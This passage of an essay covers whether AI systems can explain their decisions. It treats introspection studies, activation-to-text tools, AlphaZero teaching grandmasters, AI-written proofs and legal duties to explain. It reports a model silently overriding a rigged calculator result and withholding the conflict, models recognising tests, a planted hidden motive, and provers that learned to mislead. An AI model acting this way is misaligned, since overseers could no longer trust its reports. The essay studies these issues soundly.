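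They also re-examined experiments in which a model sees examples labelled according to its own activations and has to predict the next label. In one, the examples were short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Models predicted the labels well, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models' accuracy did not by itself show that they could read their own states. When the researchers shuffled the data so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the statements, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the most common label.

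Even when an AI system correctly explains its answer, the explanation is not evidence of introspection if anyone could have worked it out from the question. The same applies to the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave.

Singh and colleagues accept that the injection test avoids this problem, because nothing in the prompt reveals the concept. Their remaining objection concerns Lindsey's fourth condition, for which he admits he has only indirect evidence. That condition matters a good deal to a philosopher but less to a reviewer, who mainly needs the report to change when the real reason changes. But an alarm that signals only "something is unusual" would not meet even that need, because a rejected applicant could not learn from it why the system had turned them down.

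### Training models to describe themselves

If models are poor at describing their workings, training might help, as practice at talking about a skill seems to help athletes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing research tools to establish facts about a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained copies of it to state them. The facts covered which inputs activate a given internal pattern, what happens to the output if researchers swap in activations from a different input, and whether deleting part of the input, such as a hint, would change the answer.

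They also trained other models to explain the same Llama model. The table gives two scores for the first kind of question, where higher is better and the maximum is 100. The first is for matching a reference description, and the second is for predicting when a pattern drawn from ordinary text would be active.

| Explainer | Match with reference | Prediction on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, after training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
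| A close variant, tuned to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| A much larger Llama model (best version) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| An unrelated model of similar size | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| The same model, without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training helped a great deal with the reference descriptions. On ordinary text, the same model beat a relative almost nine times its size, so raw ability did not make up for being a different system. But the close variant did about as well, and Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more they resembled the target. The advantage may come from similar internal representations rather than from introspection, much as a nurse from the same ward might explain a colleague's alarm better than a more eminent outsider.

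The method is also limited because training makes the copy slightly different from the original model it describes. The copy also learns from other tools' answers, so it will probably learn their mistakes too.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that accurate reports can appear without any training in reporting. They trained models to choose products for 100 invented characters, such as washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had a hidden formula for how much an option *x* was worth:

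$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Each *x*<sub>i</sub> is a feature such as noise or price, the fraction scales it from 0 to 1, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the weight the character gives it. The weights were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and the training data contained only choices. The researchers worked out from the model's choices which weights it was using, as Goldberg had done with clinicians. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights.

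Early in training, the weights that a model with 32 billion parameters gave to different factors in its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it stated. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. Further training improved its reports, whereas Ericsson and Simon thought that practice makes human skills harder to report.

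Only the largest of these models recovered in this way. The smaller ones also learned to choose well, but by the end two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference in a layer early enough for the parts that produce language to use it. A 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately did much better when the researchers confined its training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which supports this explanation.

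They then looked for a sign of truthful reporting that does not require reading the report. In 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate model, they measured how much each component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means the same pattern, averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This is evidence that accurate reports and choices had a common cause, as Lindsey's second condition requires. However, the setting was very narrow, since few real decisions depend on only five weights.

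### Translating activity into words

Researchers can also use interpretability methods to learn what a model represents and computes from its internal activity, without asking the model. These methods resemble cognitive task analysis of a human expert, but they do not require the model's cooperation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. It starts with two copies of the model. One learns to write a description of a list of activations, and the other learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Nobody knows the correct description, so the training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. If *h* is the original list, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average over many texts, the score is:

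$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect rebuild scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Two copies of a model could in principle pass each other coded messages that only look like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. They also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the description already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the edited text back into activations and fed the difference into the model. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme that fitted the mouse.

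In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been told to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that answer. A second method, which traces influences through the network, supported this. A user who trusted the written answer would have assumed that the figure came from the tool.

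The tool also picks up things that models leave out of their written reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude was treating its task as a test on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an automated investigator look for it. The investigator found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 per cent without it.

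The descriptions can also be wrong, and they often invent details of the text that the model was reading, such as a quotation that is not there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred as the model moved from word to word. They could check these patterns only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up what a model "suspected". They tested claims of that kind indirectly, for example by making a test scenario more realistic and seeing whether signs of suspicion became rarer. Like the experts it might replace, the tool produces plausible explanations whether or not they are true.

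*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found with standard methods that parts of its brain seemed to respond. An investigator who wants to rely on an interpretability method should first run it on an untrained network to see whether it gives plausible explanations there too.

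### How far a full explanation is possible

Some researchers had hoped to go beyond translating a network's activity into text and explain every mechanism inside it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from that aim in 2025 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), and Anthropic's team has now done the same. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

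Other researchers have become more hopeful. The field had largely given up on studying single neurons, the smallest units of a network, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Their colleague Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, suggests as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

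If so, the parts of a network are easier to describe than most researchers had thought. A reviewer would still need to know which parts mattered in a particular case and how they combined. Similarly, a book of all the patterns a chess master knows would not explain why the master chose a particular move.

### What would carry over to a superhuman system

These success rates were measured on particular models. Opus 4.1 is more than a year old, and the models Singh, Li and Atkinson studied were far weaker than the best current ones. The two most capable models Lindsey tested also performed best, and accurate reports returned only in the largest model of Atkinson's first series, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But among Lindsey's other models, capability and introspection were not closely related, and he notes that a model with better access to its own states might also be better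 at deceiving people about them.

Asking AI systems to explain their reasoning is also becoming less useful in one respect. Lindsey's December update reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If a superhuman delegate continued this trend, reviewers would have less to read, making it more important to examine the system's internal workings.

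A reviewer with access to a system's internals should still be able to record, replay and alter its decisions, as long as the system is a neural network. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually lacks this access. With it, a reviewer could remove a patient's postcode from the file, run the case again, and see whether the recommendation changed, without understanding anything else about how the system works. However, the reviewer would first have to think of testing the postcode, and a superhuman system might rely on a combination of facts that nobody would think to test.

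Translation is less certain to carry over, because it depends on human language having words for what the system represents. The reference descriptions in Li's study and the summaries used to initialize Anthropic's translation tool are both in ordinary prose. If a system used a concept that no human has named, the tool would probably offer the nearest familiar phrase. The activations rebuilt from that phrase might then match the originals poorly, in which case researchers would know that the phrase had missed something but not what. The concept could still be teachable, since researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from a chess program.

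## Whether people can follow superhuman knowledge once it is expressed

The chess program was AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained only by having it play against itself, without any human games. It became stronger than any human player. That makes it a good test of how much superhuman knowledge people can take in, because they might have been unable to grasp its best ideas.

### Human ideas in a self-taught program

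In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched the network for familiar chess concepts. They started with those that programmers of older chess engines had already written as formulas, such as king safety and mobility. For each concept they fitted a probe, a simple equation, to predict the concept's value from the network's activations. Many of the probes did well, often better than probes given only the board position, so the network had apparently learned something like these concepts on its own. Early in training, its evaluation of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only later.

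The match was incomplete, and a probe shows only a correlation. A network can contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move. Still, the result is encouraging, because teaching has to start from ideas that the teacher and pupil share.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for what AlphaZero knew and people did not. Their method had four steps:

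1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Those positions probably depend on something the program learned late.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated them.
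3. They tested whether each direction was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained on positions that illustrated the concept and then tried new ones. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They tested for novelty by asking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the direction better than patterns from top human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those left.

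The second step is a small optimisation problem. Let *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> be the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> the list for a rejected line. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* that solves:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

The product *v* · *z* scores how strongly the concept is present, so the chosen line must score at least as high as the rejected line at every move. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the total size of the weights small makes most of them zero, so the concept depends on few activations. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations towards human concepts they had found in a similar way, it solved more puzzles on those themes, which partly answers the worry about correlation.

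Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations beside them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
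| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The researchers had also trained their artificial pupil on random positions to see how much of its progress came from practice of any kind, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles in the middle phase. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a better feel for AlphaZero's general style. However, the scores may also understate what the players had learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

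In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to that square. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the defence of Black's king, though it seems to waste time. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained in a sentence or two what it achieved. The grandmaster already had the words to explain the idea but had not thought of trying it.

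Another concept, which involved playing for space instead of winning back a lost pawn, did not get across. A grandmaster found the right move on this theme before any teaching, then rejected AlphaZero's move on it afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that the rules of thumb people learn, such as getting the king to safety early, lead them to give some considerations too much weight. Each consideration has a name in any chess manual, but how much it should count in a given position is much harder to convey.

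The grandmasters were taught entirely by example, as Polanyi would have predicted, with no definition of any concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that conveying such knowledge might require new language, and say they avoided the need for it by relying on champions' ability to generalise from a few cases. This worked to some extent, but it means that so far only people who know an enormous number of chess patterns have shown that they can learn these concepts. A club player given the same puzzles might have learned nothing, and a tribunal that asked for a written explanation of a concept would still not get one.

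The study does not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the candidates that failed the third step may have included not only superhuman ideas too difficult for the weaker network, but also ideas it already had and quirks of a single position.

### Proofs that run ahead of their readers

In chess the reasons stayed largely unstated. Mathematics provides the opposite case, in which every step of the reasoning is written down.

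On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard certain sums are. It concerns two numbers that anyone can calculate from a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, they are:

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For larger grids, both numbers become sums of a vast number of products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, and the conjecture was that the permanent has none. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's result is that for an *n* by *n* grid, any procedure built from additions and multiplications needs at least about exp(*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>) of them, for some constant *c*. A short calculation shows that this eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*:

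$$n^k = e^{k \log n} < e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} \quad \text{once} \quad (\log n)^{1/3} > \frac{k}{c}$$

A reader who follows that line knows why the bound settles the conjecture, but not why the bound is true. The proof of the bound is set out in a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Aaronson, a specialist in the field, could give only a rough outline the next day. Both proofs seemed to involve some difficult kind of compression, followed by diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

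The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is much further from anyone's grasp. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it three days earlier as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the questions that the Lean community had to answer before certifying it the next day:

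- Does the formal statement match the conjecture as mathematicians understand it?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it exploit a bug in the core of Lean?

Nobody had to follow the argument to answer these. In McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge himself wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

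Checking that a conclusion follows is different from understanding why it does. Someone who understands a proof can usually say which step would fail if an assumption were dropped, leave out what is unnecessary, and try the same idea on a similar problem. A program that checks Lean code does none of this, but it can get through 17 million lines, which a human reader probably would not.

People can come to understand what AI discovers. On the day VP ≠ VNP was resolved, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a faster method for finding the minimum-weight set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas and that they carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. They can presumably explain the result. According to Torres, Aaronson expects the equivalent work on the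 Riemann proof to take years.

### Whether understanding is the point

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected on 11 September 2026 to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight. Solutions to famous problems used to be a reliable sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would discuss and simplify them for years until they were fit for a textbook. The medallists fear that proofs will arrive too fast for anyone to do this work.

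In an interview with the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (*数学在被毁灭？*, 2026), Stanislav Smirnov, another signatory, said friends had told him that mathematicians sound like diggers complaining about the excavator. He answered that they are working on an archaeological site, where an excavator is faster but may wreck the finds.

Timothy Gowers, a medallist who did not sign, thinks this overstates the agreement among mathematicians. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum from people who seek understanding in order to solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand. But he supports the medallists on one point. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and happened to find a pattern in the differences between successive powers. When a teacher later explained the topic, he understood it much better than he would have without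 those hours of play. If that is typical, even an excellent explanation cannot supply the part of understanding that comes from the search.

Two more replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that expertise has always been selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, and the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but asks why anyone should assume that AI will be good only at proving.

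Nguyen is right that people can safely build on a theorem whose proof they do not understand, because the statement of a theorem is short and exact, so they know what has been proved. But the classification of finite simple groups had many authors who each understood part of the proof, and there may be nobody who understands any part of a new proof from a machine.

### Asking authors to explain on video

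STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make sure that somebody understands the results in its papers. Its *Explaining the New Policies* gives as the reason that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. People who write papers this way probably could not answer questions about their own results. The conference had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and lists 1,665 for 2027.

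Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, every submission now needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one human author explains the main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and a reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

This is an unusual duty to give reasons. The committee asks whether a person can now explain why the result holds, not how it was found, and the authors may say openly that an AI found it. A correct proof that nobody yet understands could therefore fail. That may be acceptable for a conference where people come to learn from each other, but it would be a strange rule for deciding what is true.

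The test is also fairly easy to pass dishonestly. A recording allows no follow-up questions, so an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. Reviewers also do not have to watch the recording. Ten minutes of live questions per paper would reveal more, but would take about 280 hours for 1,665 papers.

### Harder to put into words, or easier

A superhuman system's competence will probably be harder to put into words than a person's, because the system may use concepts with no human counterpart. Schut and colleagues chose champions partly because AlphaZero's ideas might be just within their reach, in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described as the space between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. As a system moves further ahead of the best people, fewer of its ideas will be within anyone's reach, even with help.

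An AI's reasons may also be too long for a person to survey. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages of prose. Someone who read 20 pages every day would finish in a little over eight years, and would by then have forgotten the beginning. Alpöge guessed that most of that length is unnecessary, so a better-edited proof might be far shorter, but nobody knows how short.

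The case that people can follow superhuman knowledge is stronger than it may look. A nurse who wants to teach a newcomer the "look of the infant" has to wait for a sick baby and has other work to do, whereas AlphaZero can supply as many contrasting positions as a pupil wants. In Schut and colleagues' test, 50 rounds of training on well-chosen examples gave the weaker network a level of skill on a concept that would have taken it 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of playing against itself. A system that uses language could explain one decision differently to a parent, a junior doctor and a judge, and answer the same question for as long as each of them kept asking it, which human experts lack the time and patience to do.

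Formal proof offers a check that human experts could not offer in the past, because a weak and simple program can confirm a stronger system's reasoning without anyone having to trust that system. AI can also help readers check human work. On the day the Lean community certified Alpöge's code, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo appeared with another attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that people using AI models found problems in it within hours.

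Patient, tailored explanations have a weakness that formal proofs do not share. A system that can fit an explanation to what a listener knows can also exploit what the listener tends to miss, so a person who feels that everything has become clear may only have been persuaded. The sneaky provers described earlier learned to mislead a small model in a similar way, whereas a proof's style does not affect whether Lean accepts it.

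### Where answers can be checked

The limit on how much superhuman knowledge people can absorb is much more serious in some fields than in others. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth about a position is much easier to establish than the truth at the frontiers of medicine or science. They could score the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's moves because AlphaZero wins. If its ideas had been nonsense, players who adopted them would soon have lost games.

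Medicine is in between. Suppose a superhuman system taught doctors to see a new sign of infection by showing them pairs of babies. Even if the doctors never managed to describe the sign, a hospital could test whether it indicated infection, as it could with the nurses' "sick eyes", but the test would require many patients.

A planning committee weighing houses against a landscape has no such test. If a superhuman delegate trained the councillors on examples and their decisions then came closer to its own, nobody could tell from that alone whether they had become wiser or merely more obedient. Formal proof would not help much either. A system could prove that a scheme satisfied a list of conditions, but most of the dispute would be over the first question on the Lean community's list, which is whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Residents may disagree about what counts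 as spoiling their valley, so there may be no shared meaning to check the statement against, as there is for the Riemann hypothesis.

People can therefore rely on a theorem once it has been checked, even if understanding it takes years. In a dispute over the valley, they have little besides the reasons to judge by, so they have to follow those reasons well enough to disagree with them.

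## Whether a superhuman delegate should meet a standard human experts never met

Disputes like the one over the valley already go to councillors and planning inspectors, who explain only the main points of their decisions. Some philosophers think it would be inconsistent to ask more of a machine. The parity argument applies this thought to a superhuman delegate:

1. Human experts have never given complete reasons for their judgments.
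2. People are nevertheless right to let experts decide.
3. Like cases deserve like treatment, and a superhuman delegate that explains itself as well as a human expert does is a like case.
4. Therefore, incomplete reasons should not bar a superhuman delegate from deciding.

The regress of rules makes the first premise true of everybody. The other two are harder to defend.

### The case for equal treatment

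Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Young (2022) describes research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who similarly think opaque algorithms bother people because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

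Zerilli and colleagues want algorithmic decisions to come with the kind of explanation people give each other, which cites beliefs and goals. A lender would tell an applicant that the system took her missed payments as a sign that she might not repay, and would leave out the calculations. In later work that Peters quotes in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), Zerilli proposed testing whether such explanations help people predict a system's decisions at least as well as human experts' explanations help people predict the experts' decisions. Researchers could measure this, whereas an explanation can sound reasonable without helping anyone predict the system's decisions.

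The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the causes involved, but doctors often lack that knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is "a lethal prejudice". He wanted regulators instead to approve each system only for tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep checking its accuracy.

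This argument is convincing for aspirin because the tablets are all alike, so a trial is a good guide to the next one. But a delegate running infection control would keep meeting situations no trial had included.

London discusses an example that also shows what accuracy tests can miss. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. It was right, but only because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used these predictions to decide whom to send home, some asthmatics could have died. London answers that the network was accurate about deaths under existing care, and that nobody should use it for another purpose without testing it for that use first. A trial would probably have exposed the problem, but only after some asthmatics had gone home. A doctor who knew that the network treated asthma as a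 good sign could have objected before the trial began.

Later writers on medical AI often distinguish systems that advise from systems that act alone. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against autonomous systems that nobody can explain, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A superhuman delegate would act alone, with no doctor to notice the asthma problem.

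### What human experts have besides their reasons

People are right to rely on experts partly because of arrangements that do not depend on how well any one expert explains a decision. Peters mentions a similar objection from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that institutions can make up for the limits of individual minds.

A surgeon has colleagues who trained elsewhere and can tell a court that an operation was a mistake. A surgeon can also lose their licence or be sued. Surgeons treat one patient at a time, so one surgeon's bad habit harms a limited number of people. A superhuman delegate would have no human peers, and if a thousand hospitals used the same model, it could make the same mistake in all of them.

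Legislators could replace some of these protections. They could make the system's owner pay for any harm, and allow the system to choose antibiotics but not to close wards. A regulator could withdraw a faulty model everywhere within a day, which is much faster than retraining a profession.

The mental make-up that experts share with the people who judge them is harder to replace. Judges know from experience how tiredness or pride can distort a decision, so they can guess at some of what a surgeon leaves out. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill treats this shared make-up as the main difference between people and machines. Human thinking is opaque, but it evolved slowly and is much the same in everyone, so its failures are familiar. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, so they may fail in ways nobody has seen. Hill mentions Bostrom's fear of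 an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, and a more ordinary worry that algorithms will invent new and better-hidden forms of racism. He adds that if some new kind of human were as varied and unpredictable as AI, people should not entrust decisions to them either.

Hill probably understates the risks of human opacity, given what DNA tests revealed about the hair examiners. But familiar failures are easier to guard against. His objection is a reason to examine AI systems more closely, though not necessarily to demand fuller explanations from them. As he points out, a system that is good at plausible explanations could use them to hide processes that would alarm people. Testing the system and inspecting its internal activity would address that danger more directly.

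### Reasons that people live up to

Peters questions whether human and machine explanations are as similar as the parity argument assumes. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. But when researchers asked them to choose between the same faces again, they picked the one they had defended.

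Their explanations were false about the past but became a guide to what they would do next. Peters argues that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it, partly because others criticise them if they do not. This is a psychological counterpart to Schauer's point that a judge's stated reason is a commitment. By contrast, a separate program that explains a neural network's decisions does not affect how the network makes them.

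Peters infers from the rarity of complaints about inconsistency that people mostly keep to their reasons. But such complaints may be rare only because few people compare one decision with the next. Consistency also doesn't make a reason good, since the people in the experiment were keeping to reasons that a magician's trick had led them to give. The contrast between people and machines is also smaller for a language model that can read its own earlier explanations, because its developers could train it to follow them and check whether it did.

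Peters adds that a doctor's intuition may have started as explicit, well-founded rules that the doctor has since forgotten, while a neural network finds patterns in data without such guidance. Some intuitions do start that way, but the neonatal nurses relied on many cues that weren't in any textbook.

### Why people were let off lightly

The standard for human experts partly reflects what people can manage and what it is fair to put them through, but the parity argument treats it as a measure of how much explanation is enough. The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations, note that people's right to privacy protects them from some kinds of inspection. American courts shield judges from questions about their deliberations, but apart from trade secrets and patients' privacy, there is no comparable reason to shield a machine's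 activations.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that explanations in terms of goals and beliefs are not enough when a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail. If a loose cable makes a self-driving car hit a wall, learning that the car "thought" the road was clear does not help the engineer who needs to find the cable.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that even a full explanation of a model would leave out why its makers built it that way. The people who chose what it should predict and which data to train it on can give reasons for their choices, and so can the people who decided to use it. A hospital that cannot explain why its system treated one baby can still explain why it put the system in charge, what evidence it had, and who can overrule it.

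### Running the case again

The parity argument also overlooks that a reviewer can rerun a machine's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a surgeon's. Guthrie and colleagues could not tell which judges the irrelevant $10 million demand had influenced. Anyone who suspected an AI judge of the same weakness could give it the case hundreds of times each with and without the demand. Reruns can also expose a false explanation. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity and a second program that explains the predictions by citing age, because the two are correlated in the records. A reviewer could change only the age in a file, then only the ethnicity, and see which change affected the prediction.

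This test works best for single decisions based on a fixed file. If a system has run infection control for a year, its early choices affected which patients fell ill later, and no file records what would have happened otherwise. The results would also mislead reviewers if the system recognised the test and behaved differently.

### A thousand copies as expert witnesses

Suppose a superhuman system decides against operating on a child, the child dies, and the parents sue. No human surgeon can tell whether the decision was sound. The company that built the system runs a thousand copies of it on the child's records, and every copy recommends against the operation. The company argues that a thousand superhuman specialists should count as a responsible body of medical opinion, since 11 spinal surgeons once did.

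The copies of the model should count as one opinion at most, because they have the same weights and read the same file, and so share any blind spots. Their agreement shows only that the decision was not a fluke. Disagreement would be more informative. If 400 of the copies had recommended operating, the child's treatment would have depended partly on chance, which the company would find hard to defend.

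A formula from statistics shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that *n* witnesses each estimate the risk of an operation, that they are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The table applies the formula to some invented correlations.

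| Witnesses | Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 identical copies | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 models with similar training | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 models with very different training | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 11 surgeons | 0.2 | 3.7 |

With a correlation of 0.5, no number of models could be worth more than two independent opinions. A court should therefore care much more about how the models differ than about how many there are. Choosing models from different companies is not enough, because they may have learned from much of the same text. Researchers could estimate the correlation by giving the models old cases with known outcomes and counting how often they make the same mistakes. The diversity that worries Hill would be useful, because agreement between models is stronger evidence if they would normally fail in different ways.

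Differently trained models of similar ability could therefore be a responsible body of opinion in some fields, provided they had good records and could show a judge how they had weighed the risks, as *Bolitho* requires of doctors. They would probably be better witnesses than human surgeons, who might reject the system's best decisions along with its worst because both departed from ordinary practice. But in the dispute over the valley no outcomes are known, so nobody could tell whether the models agreed because they were right or because they had made the same mistake.

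### What the law now asks of automated decisions

European law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Citing trade secrecy, the credit firm told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

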